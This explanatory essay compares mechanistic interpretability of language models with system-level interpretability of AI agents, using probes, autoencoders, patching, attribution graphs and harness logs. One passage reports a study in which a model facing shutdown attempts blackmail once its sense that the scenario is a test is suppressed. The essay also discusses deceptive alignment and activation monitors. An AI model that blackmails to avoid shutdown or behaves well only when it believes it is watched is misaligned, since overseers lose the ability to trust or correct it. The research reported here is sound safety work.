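# Mechanistic interpretability of models and system-level interpretability of AI agents

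## What an AI agent is made of and what it means to interpret it

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. The program sends text to the model, carries out any actions specified in the model's output, and sends back the results as more text until the task is over. Companies now use agents to write software, operate websites and answer customers. When an agent does the wrong thing, an engineer or auditor has to work out why, and there are two broad ways to do so. Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by finding the internal computations that cause it. System-level interpretability explains the agent's behaviour from the recorded inputs, actions, results, memory and permissions of the whole system.

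Interpreting an agent differs from interpreting a language model because an agent contains other components as well as the model. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describe the model as the agent's reasoning engine, with perception, memory, tools and a feedback loop around it. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single question and answer as the limiting case, an agent that may call its model only once and takes no external action.

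### The model

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and represents each by its integer index in the model's vocabulary. The model replaces every integer with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model used in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026), has 28 layers.

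Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both steps add their result to the vector that came in. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer takes the vector x at one position and computes

y = x + attention(x and the vectors before it)

x′ = y + feedforward(y)

and x′ goes on to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model's work as a step-by-step refinement of the information in it.

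After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. If z_i is the score of token i, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

and the software draws the next token from these probabilities. The whole computation, from input tokens to probabilities, is one forward pass, and it yields one token. The software adds that token to the text and runs another pass, so a reply of forty tokens takes forty passes.

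The weights are the numbers inside the attention and feed-forward steps, about seven billion of them in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training sets them, and they are the same for every request. The activations are the vectors and other temporary values that the model computes while it processes an input, so they differ from one input to another.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) starts from the fact that developers design a model's training process but don't write its weights, and in almost all cases don't understand the mechanisms that result. A programmer can read the source code of a faulty payroll system, but a model's weights are only numbers, and researchers need special tools to interpret them. Linear probes are simple classifiers that read a property from the model's activations, and sparse autoencoders rewrite the activations as a small number of active features. Other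 methods trace circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation.

### The harness

A model cannot look up an order or change a file by itself. The harness is the software that lets it do such things. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, the harness determines what the model receives, which tools it may call, where state is kept, how results return, when to check the work, how to recover from errors and when to stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, as an example of a harness, with Claude as the model inside it.

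*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns all reasoning to the model, and execution, memory, communication and logging to the harness. The division may be less clean than that, because developers now train frontier models with particular harnesses, which makes the harness part of how the agent behaves, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026). For example, Anthropic publishes ready-made tool definitions for jobs such as running shell commands and editing files, and *How tool use works* reports that the company optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact definitions. Anthropic says Claude therefore calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing, but gives no figure. If that is right, a builder can make an agent worse by rewriting a tool's definition, even if the model and the tool's code stay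 the same.

### An order lookup, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent where order 4471 is. Before the model computes anything, the harness assembles the context, which is the full text the model will receive. The context contains the shop's standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, the conversation so far, any notes from memory or documents that the harness retrieved, and the customer's question. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a similar process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Codex harness adds a message about file permissions and network access, then any instructions from the developer and the user, then the working directory, and then the user's typed message.

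One of the tool definitions in the shop's context describes a function, get_order, that takes an order number. The model runs its forward passes and produces, token by token, a tool call such as `{"name": "get_order", "input": {"order_id": "4471"}}`. The sample call in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* also includes an identifier, which lets the harness match the result to the request later. The call is only text at this point, and nothing has happened outside the model.

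The harness then decides whether to permit the call. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, it checks, in order, the operator's own scripts (hooks), rules that deny a call, rules that require confirmation, the session's general permission mode, rules that allow a call, and finally a function in the operator's application that decides any remaining cases. A deny rule overrides even a narrower allow rule. The shop's operator has put get_order on the list of allowed tools and no deny rule matches, so the call passes without a prompt to a human. Anthropic explains for Claude Code that instructions in the context influence which calls the model produces but do not change what the harness permits. In one of the toolkit's settings, auto mode, a classifier model reviews actions such as shell commands before they run, so the run also depends on that model's output.

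The harness then runs get_order, which queries the shop's database and returns a dispatch date and a delivery date. The harness adds this result to the conversation and sends the model the original context again, along with the tool call and the result. The model receives the definition of get_order and its output, but never the code behind it. New forward passes produce a sentence for the customer, and the loop ends because that output contains no tool call.

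The agent can fail here in many ways while the model does nothing unusual. If the database row is out of date, the customer gets a wrong delivery date even though the model called the tool correctly and summarized the result accurately. If an operator has denied get_order by its bare name, Claude Code removes the tool from the context, and the model replies without any order lookup in its input. A rule that denies only some uses of a tool leaves the definition in the context, and the harness blocks a matching call after the model produces it. An operator who searches the log for refused calls will therefore find one under the narrower rule but none under the bare-name rule.

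### Trajectory and trace

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write an agent's run as a trajectory

τ = (s0, a0, o0, s1, a1, o1, …, sT)

where s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t the action that it takes and o_t the observation that comes back. "Internal" here means internal to the agent: its context, its memory and the variables that it keeps track of, as opposed to the model's activations. In the order lookup, s0 is the assembled context with the customer's question, a0 the call to get_order, o0 the answer from the database, s1 the context with that answer in it, and a1 the reply to the customer. Correctness and failure belong to τ as a whole. With a stale row in the database, a0 is right, a1 reports o0 accurately, and the run still fails.

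Aghzal and colleagues give rules for how an agent moves from one step to the next. The agent updates its memory with the latest observation, in token form x_t, according to h_t = u(h_{t−1}, x_t). A policy then chooses an action, a_t = π(h_t, x_t), which changes the environment to E_{t+1} = f_env(E_t, a_t). The next observation comes from this new environment. The language model is part of π. In a typical agent, u is largely harness code, while f_env represents the behavior of the shop's database, a website or a file system, which the agent's builder may not control.

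A trace is the stored record of a trajectory, and it can contain much less than the trajectory itself. In Codex, for example, Bolin reports that the harness receives the model's reasoning as a summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt, so a trace on the user's machine contains only the summary in readable form. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces its list of messages with a shorter list, part of which is also encrypted. An investigator who has only the later context cannot recover the earlier steps.

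The record of the environment can also be incomplete. If the harness did not save the row that get_order returned, a query made next week may return a corrected row instead. More generally, Zhu and colleagues state that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of reasoning paths, intermediate states or exchanges between agents, though they cite two earlier papers for this, not a count of deployments.

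### Two questions

Someone who studies the model wants to know which computation inside it produced a particular output, which is a string of tokens such as the call to get_order. Studying the whole system means explaining the outcome, which is what happened to the customer, by tracing the sequence of inputs, actions and permissions that produced it.

Answering one question can leave the other open. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier version of the study by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, describes a web agent that uses the same site before and after a content update. The model's internal computations may be identical both times while the results differ. Methods confined to the model cannot explain this difference, because the activations diverge only after the action, when the website's response enters the next context.

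It also happens that a record contains everything the model received and still does not settle what the output depended on. In the later version of the study, the harness gave a web agent a list of the actions available on each page. The researchers took steps at which the agent had chosen a valid action and corrupted the model's representation of that list with random noise. The choice changed only where the list was its sole source. In about half of the valid steps the agent had already used the same value earlier in the run, and there the model recovered it from the history of past actions. A log of the context would show the list and the history side by side, with no indication of which one mattered. (An investigator without the weights could delete the list from the text and run the step again, which is a cruder test of the same dependence.)

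The two approaches also differ in timing. For each step, *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) compares what the task requires, what the model signals internally, and what the running system does. If the shop's agent gives the customer a delivery date without calling get_order, the log shows that the lookup is missing, while the activations might show whether the model carried a signal that a tool was necessary. As Tatsat and Shater stress, logs arrive after the model has acted, while activations can be read beforehand. A permission check also comes before the action, since the harness holds the call as text until a rule allows it. But activations provide information from before the call exists, including at steps where no call follows.

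Chaduvula and colleagues observe that mechanistic methods remain focused on a single inference step. This describes current practice more than a hard limit, since whoever runs the model can save its activations at every step. Connecting those activations into an account of the whole run is difficult because much of the run takes place outside the model. The table shows what each approach can observe in principle, assuming access to the weights for mechanistic methods and a harness that logs what it does for system-level methods.

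| Part of the agent | From inside the model | From the record of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Model computation | Weights, and the activations at every layer in each forward pass | The text that went in and came out, with any written reasoning that the provider returns |
| Tool use | The computation that leads up to a tool call, or to the lack of one | The call, its arguments, the result and any error |
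| Memory | The effect of remembered text once it is in the context, and facts that the weights encode | What the harness wrote, fetched, shortened or dropped |
| Retrieval | Whether the output depended on a particular passage | The query, the documents that came back and their provenance |
| Permissions | The effect of permission text in the context, but not the harness's ruling | The request, the rule that matched and the permission decision |
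| Logging | Nothing about the log itself, which the harness writes outside the model | What the harness stored, and those gaps that other records expose |

Zhu and colleagues complain that current tools give little visibility into which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored. A memory can be ignored in two ways. If the harness never fetched the customer's change of address, its log of memory operations can establish that. If the harness fetched the note but the model replied as though the note were not there, the log shows only that the note was in the context and that the reply conflicts with it. Finding out why requires examining the model's computation or experimenting on its input.

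### Interpretability, explainability and observability

Writers in this area often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. When Zhu and colleagues distinguish the two, they define interpretability as a person's ability to understand the cause of a decision or the logic of a model, and explainability as the techniques that make the model understandable. Chaduvula and colleagues instead associate interpretability with models designed to be transparent, and explainability with methods that explain a model after it is built. They discuss mechanistic interpretability among these methods, so by their distinction it is a form of explainability despite its name.

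*Conversable Complexity* (2026) reports a broader usage, in which interpretability means how legible, predictable and causally traceable a thing is to a human observer. The evidence may come from the thing's interior, its behaviour or its surroundings. A reconstruction of the order lookup from logs therefore counts as interpretability, just as a circuit does, provided it identifies causes. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agentic interpretability" for a different idea, a conversation in which the model helps a user understand it.

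Observability comes from engineering, where it means inferring a system's condition from its outputs. For an agent, it depends mainly on instrumentation, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* assigns it to the harness, which logs and traces every step. Tatsat and Shater extend the term to reading activations during a run, which they call "internal observability". An agent can be observable without its behavior being explained. A complete log of the order lookup shows that the stale row came back before the agent sent the customer the wrong date. To show that the row caused the error, somebody has to compare the two dates, or rerun the step with a corrected row and see whether the reply changes.

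## The case for explaining agents from inside the model

A shop might run its support agent through 1,000 test conversations and find that in twelve of them the agent gives a delivery date without calling get_order. The developers now know how often the agent skips the lookup, and they can search the twelve conversations for something in common. They still don't know which computation in the model produced a date instead of a tool call. If they rewrite the standing instructions and the failure doesn't appear in the next 1,000 conversations, the new wording may have removed the cause, or it may have made the failure too rare for the test to catch.

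Aghzal and colleagues argue along these lines that behavioural evaluation is not enough for agents. They accept that it is necessary, but say it shows that an agent fails and when, but not why at the level of internal computation. They add that an evaluation may miss rare failures. If the agent skips the lookup once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing the failure, while a shop with 100,000 conversations a year should expect it about ten times.

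They also want researchers to identify the mechanism that commits a model to a plan, so that a monitor can stop a failure in time. They object to fixing agents with better training data instead, arguing that developers who train against observed failures don't know what caused them and may damage the model's internal representations in ways that behavioural tests miss. They don't measure how often this happens.

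In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "interpretability gap" to mean the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They worry most about deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in tests but its actual aims are different, because safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) both depend on observed behaviour. They leave open whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to catch such a model.

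### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the explanations it seeks, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns only the neural network and accounts for the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, rather than to a convenient fiction that predicts well. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces every step from cause to effect. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the same definition and describes falsifiable explanations as those that yield testable predictions.

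Most everyday explanations of the skipped lookup do not meet this definition. "The agent wanted to answer quickly" appeals to a purpose, and "the agent skips the lookup more often when the message is long" reports a correlation. An explanation that meets it might identify a direction in the activations at layer 15 that represents "the date is already known", trace how an attention step wrote it there, and show how later layers used it to lower the score of the token that opens a tool call. It would also predict that removing that direction would bring back the tool call.

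Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect such explanations to exist because a network that handles new inputs well must have learned regularities from its training data, and its internal structure embodies them. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer, which is a stricter standard than matching the model's outputs. For example, two programs might have given the same delivery estimates in every test so far, though one uses a table of postcodes and the other uses the distance to the warehouse. A description of the first program would still be a wrong explanation of the second.

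*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a narrow technical use of "mechanistic" that requires a causal claim and a broad use that covers any exploration of a model's internals. The difference matters for the methods below because some only read the activations, while others change them to see what happens.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is the cheapest of these methods. To build one for the skipped lookup, the developers would run the agent many times and save the activation vector h at one layer and one position, for example the last token of the context, just before the reply begins. They would label each vector y = 1 if the agent went on to skip the lookup and y = 0 if it made the call. The probe computes

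p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where w is a list of coefficients as long as h, b is a single number and p is the estimated probability of a skipped lookup. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over the saved examples. Geometrically, w is a direction, and w·h measures how far the activation points along it. If w·h + b comes to 0, the probe gives a probability of 0.5, and if it comes to 2, about 0.88. The developers would then test the probe on conversations that they had kept out of the fitting.

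Running the fitted probe takes one multiplication and one addition per entry of h, so the harness could run it on every step and pause the run whenever p passed a threshold. Aghzal and colleagues got a usable warning from such a probe on a web agent before the model produced any output tokens.

A successful probe establishes a correlation. The activations contain information about the coming failure, but the model may not use it, and the probe may have detected something else, such as the length of the customer's message. Following earlier philosophical work, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an activation represents a property only if it meets two further conditions. The activation must contribute to the model's performance, so that removing the information makes performance worse. It must also be possible to misinform the model by inserting the information where it doesn't belong, causing a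 predictable mistake. Testing these conditions requires interventions, so a probe alone cannot establish them.

A monitor that raises an alarm before most skipped lookups is useful even if developers don't know why it works, as long as real conversations resemble the ones in its training set. If the prompt format or the tools change, the correlation it relies on may no longer hold, and without knowing the mechanism, the developers couldn't predict whether the monitor would still work.

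### Sparse autoencoders

Training a probe requires already knowing which property to look for, but a sparse autoencoder is meant to find the properties by itself. Individual neurons, the units inside the model's feed-forward steps, are hard to use for this because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

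A sparse autoencoder has two halves. Its encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer list of feature activations f, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts both halves over a large collection of saved activations to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from few features. Trainers also limit the length of the decoder's columns, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging W_dec. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Some versions fix the number of active features directly. The autoencoder that Aghzal and colleagues tried on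 their web agent has 131,072 features and a sparsity setting of 64.

Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction in the activations, and researchers label the feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. If these are all complaints about late parcels, "late parcel" is a reasonable label. But the label is also based only on correlation until someone strengthens or suppresses the feature and the output changes accordingly.

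Barez and colleagues list several known failures of autoencoders. Some features never activate, some duplicate each other, and a broad feature may split into narrow ones or lose part of its range to them. Two autoencoders trained from different random starting points can also learn different features. This last problem makes it hard to meet the demand for ontic explanations, because if two equally good autoencoders learn different features, it's unclear which ones really exist in the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method assumes features are sparse and linear. Aghzal and colleagues warn that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may have no features for how an agent selects tools or keeps track of a goal.

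### Activation patching

Activation patching tests causes directly by running a model on two nearly identical inputs that lead to different outputs, then copying one piece of the computation from one run into the other.

Here is an invented example. The clean context contains the instruction "Look up every order before answering", and in the corrupted context "order" has become "refund". The correct output is the opening of a call to get_order. The procedure has three runs:

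1. The researcher runs the model on the clean context and saves its activations. The correct output has probability 0.9.
2. The researcher runs it on the corrupted context. The probability falls to 0.1.
3. The researcher runs the corrupted context again, but overwrites the output of one component, say the attention step in layer 12 at the last position, with its saved value from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual from there, and the probability rises to 0.7.

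The share of the gap that this component recovers is

(0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75

or 75%. Since the third run differs from the second only in that one replacement, the replacement caused the rise.

If two components pass on the same information, one could recover 75% and the other 60% in separate tests, so these percentages are not shares of the effect. The percentage also depends on the scale. In log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the same three runs give about 69% instead of 75%. The result shows that restoring the component is nearly enough to recover the clean run's probability, but not whether the model needs the component. To test that, the researcher would patch from the corrupted run into the clean one. If the probability stayed close to 0.9, the information must be reaching the output by another route.

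The result also concerns only what differs between the two contexts. Both include the definition of get_order, so the experiment can't show how the model uses it. Researchers therefore need well-matched pairs, which are easy to write for short factual prompts. Aghzal and colleagues give the example of replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum", which changes the answer from Paris to Rome. But two steps of an agent usually differ in page, task and history together, and Aghzal and colleagues consider the lack of a stable baseline one of the main obstacles to using patching on agents. They also observe that most successful mechanistic explanations so far come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

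### Circuits and attribution graphs

Patching components one at a time shows which ones matter, and a circuit also describes how they connect. One well-known circuit lets a model continue a text such as "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". An early attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention step) records at each position which token came just before. At the final "Aunt", a later head, called an induction head, finds the position whose preceding token was also "Aunt". That position holds "Sally", so the head raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

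Finding circuits by hand is slow. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, automate much of the work with attribution graphs. They start by training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder rebuilds the same vector that it received, whereas the transcoder reads the residual stream and predicts the output of the model's feed-forward steps. If a^k lists the active features at layer k, the prediction for layer ℓ is

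ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

so that a feature at one layer can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. Training again penalises the prediction error together with a measure of how many features are active.

For one particular prompt, the researchers then put the transcoder in place of the feed-forward steps. They add an error term wherever its prediction is off and freeze the attention patterns at the values they had in the original run. With these corrections the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

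A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature and w_{s→t} is the strength of its connection to the target. A source with activation 2 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1 to the target's input. The graph's nodes are features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs, and its edges are these products. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The default setting removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

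In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. This weakened the Texas features but hardly changed those for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

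Only the second half of that experiment intervened on the model. An attribution graph describes causes within the stand-in, and Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses about the real model. In the smaller model that Ameisen and colleagues tested, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Agreement gets worse with distance because small discrepancies after an intervention compound from layer to layer.

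The method also often fails. Without corrections for a specific prompt, the test model's largest transcoder, with 10 million features, led to the same top token as the original model in 50% of cases, in a test that excluded tokens the model predicts with high confidence. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say their published examples are the successes.

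Some of the failures matter for agents. Because the method freezes attention, it can't explain why the model attended to one place rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B next to the correct option, but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. Choosing from a list of tools in the context probably relies on attention in a similar way, and if so, a graph of the choice would leave out why the agent chose that tool. The graphs also omit inactive features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known names suppress "can't answer" features, so the model can invent an answer because the "can't answer" features were inactive. An agent might fail to call a tool for the same kind of reason.

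Since May 2025, researchers outside Anthropic have been able to make such graphs for popular models with public weights, using a library that Anthropic released with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### Verbalizable representations

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that is much cheaper to use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for internal representations that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. An older technique, the logit lens, takes the activation at a middle layer and applies the model's final scoring step to it, as if the remaining layers did nothing. That works poorly in early layers, where the model encodes information differently. The new Jacobian lens corrects for the difference by measuring how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer:

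J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. Averaging separates a general tendency to bring up a concept from the use that one context makes of it. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling, W_U is the matrix that produces the token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities as in an ordinary forward pass. The result is a ranked list of words. It costs one matrix multiplication per layer beyond the usual scoring.

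Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. "Spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. This alone doesn't show whether the model used the concept. The researchers therefore swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, left the rest unchanged, and got the answer 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step like this, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

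These representations never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but they play a large role in some kinds of reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers built representations of the intermediate concept without the lens, then split each into a part that the lens vectors could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which was much larger, changed the answer in only 28%, and in 6% once the researchers stopped it from influencing the first part.

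Other computations don't use these representations. When the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, and asked it to name a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

One of their experiments is perhaps the best argument for looking inside the model. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a test scenario in which an assistant with access to company email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. While it processed the emails, however, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for about thirty words like "fake" and "fictional", the model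 attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its earlier restraint had therefore depended partly on treating the scenario as a test. The model's written reasoning mentioned this suspicion in 71% of the unaltered runs, so it could be found without the lens, but showing that it affected behaviour required intervening on the activations.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring these representations would be sufficient. The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection" comes out as two words. A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other, and some readings make no sense to the researchers. A harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass the lens, just as the Spanish passage did. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

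### Can an explanation be both short and accurate?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject mechanistic interpretability because they think it wrongly assumes that a detailed description of a huge model can be short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph, or about a kilobyte. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following individual molecules.

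They accept that researchers can compress a model substantially by picking out its main features. But the compressed account loses the unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the dangerous ones. They also think the record is poor. Researchers at DeepMind spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In another DeepMind project, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in user messages.

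A good reply to the objection starts with the purpose of the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that people always interpret a network at some level of precision and for some purpose, and their definition asks for an explanation of behaviour over a chosen set of inputs. A developer who wants to know why the agent skipped one lookup doesn't need to know how the model writes poetry. The argument about size also fails here, because one sentence can explain a chess program's move without containing everything the program needs to play chess. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete understanding, from pragmatic work on particular safety tasks, and the objection is much stronger against the ambitious kind.

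Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a more general answer. A network that generalises has found regularities, and anything regular has a description shorter than a list of all its outputs. People may still be unable to understand that description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they are conjecturing that people can. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and say the project is intractable without it. Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with them on this point, and nobody has established who is right.

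The two sides are closer on monitoring. Representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons at once. It is also a way of looking inside the model, and it is more like a probe than a circuit. Someone could accept their whole argument and still want the shop's harness to check the model's activations before each tool call.

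Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because rare failures were one of the main reasons for examining a model's internals. A general summary is most likely to omit unusual cases, and it is all investigators have before a failure. Afterward, they can study the exact input that caused the failure, so the summary doesn't have to cover it. I therefore expect mechanistic methods to be better at explaining a failure that has occurred than at ruling out the next one. Even explaining a failure can be laborious, since a pruned attribution graph for a short prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and an agent's context may be many thousands of tokens long.

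### What a complete account of the model would leave out

Suppose the field succeeds anyway, and the shop's developers can get a short, faithful explanation of every score the model computes in any context. In the patching example, they would learn why the opening of the get_order call has a probability of 0.9, but the software that draws the token would still pick something else in one run out of ten. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who write that "though models may think, only systems behave," deliberately leave the sampling method, tools and the rest of the surrounding software out of model-level explanations.

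The explanation would also start at the finished context and end at the text of the tool call, so it would not cover what the harness and the database do before and after.

Sometimes even the content of a plan is outside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention features that are only pointers to a process in another part of the system. If the agent keeps its plan in a file, the model's activations may represent little more than "follow the plan in the file", and a different agent may have written that file. When many agents interact, the outcome can be hard to derive from studying each agent separately, just as a market price is hard to derive from studying each trader.

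Developers also have to choose which forward pass to explain. Aghzal and colleagues describe a wrong decision followed by several steps that run properly before anything visibly goes wrong. Even a perfect explanation of the model at the step where the trouble appears would describe a sensible response to an earlier mistake. To find the earlier step, developers need the sequence of contexts, tool calls and results from the run.

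## The case for explaining agents from a record of the whole system

Zhu and colleagues argue that even a good explanation of every component may not explain why the whole agent failed. They imagine an investigator who must use a saliency map from the agent's image network (a picture that highlights the pixels it relied on), attention weights from its language model and execution logs from its tools to work out where the failure began. They accept that the component methods work, and say that researchers can apply sparse autoencoders and similar tools to an agent's perception modules with little change, but they have doubts about combining the results.

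### Why the explanations are hard to combine

The investigator's saliency maps, attention weights and logs have no common unit. Suppose a customer sends the shop's agent a photo of a delivery note, and the agent refunds the wrong order. The map highlights a smudged digit in the order number, the weights are high on a complaint about a late parcel, and the log contains a call to a refund function. Zhu and colleagues point out that nobody can compare a highlighted pixel directly with a logged action, so the investigator can't tell whether the misread digit or the choice of tool caused the mistake.

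The investigator could still settle this by correcting the digit and running the agent again. If the refund then goes to the right order, the digit mattered. If the customer only wanted to know where the parcel was, correcting the digit would change which order the agent refunds, but the agent would still make a refund. Changes in the outcome therefore provide a common unit for both components. Component explanations lack such a unit, which is a good reason to study whole runs, but they are still useful because they suggest what to change.

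Errors also take time to surface. Zhu and colleagues describe a perception error at step t that limits the agent's reasoning at t+2, influences its choice of tool at t+4 and causes a visible failure only at t+7. In the refund example, the agent might misread the digit at step 0, look up a stranger's order at step 2, decide at step 4 that this order qualifies for a refund, and pay the refund at step 7. Every step after the misreading is a reasonable response to its input. To trace the refund back to the photo, the investigator has to follow the order number from each step's output into the next step's input. Explanations of individual components don't contain those links.

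A busy shop also runs hundreds of conversations at once. Zhu and colleagues say that failures then produce thousands of component explanations, and that it becomes intractable to determine which request failed and whether a bad decision or a shortage of shared resources caused it. Finding the failed request is easier than they suggest, because a harness can give each run an identifier and copy it onto every record. Tracing a failure to shared resources is harder. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a support agent that sometimes offers generic advice because a rate limit, a cap on the number of requests, has blocked its access to the order history. The record of the failed conversation contains the refusal, but the requests that used up the limit may have come from other customers' conversations, so the investigator needs those records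 too, with accurate times.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that nobody can reduce the behaviour of the whole system to the sum of its component explanations. I doubt this is literally true, because someone who knew how each component responds to every input, and how the harness connects them, could in principle simulate any run. But component explanations leave out the connections and the actual inputs, and a record of the run can supply both. I think the argument is strongest as a claim about this missing information. Zhu and colleagues support it with hypothetical failures, and don't test whether investigators do better with system-level records. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, makes a similar case and proposes a layered framework called ATLIS.

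Zhu and colleagues suggest judging an explanation by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, rather than by how accurately it represents the model's internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, would reject an explanation that predicts well but misdescribes the computation. A shop that wants fewer wrong refunds has good reason to prefer the first standard. But an explanation that meets only that standard may, like a linear probe, stop working when the shop changes its model or tools.

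### Dividing credit among components

The most technical part of the argument concerns SHAP, a popular method of dividing the credit for a result among the inputs that contributed to it. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Let N be the set of n contributors, and let v(S) be the result when only the contributors in the group S take part. Contributor i then receives the share

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

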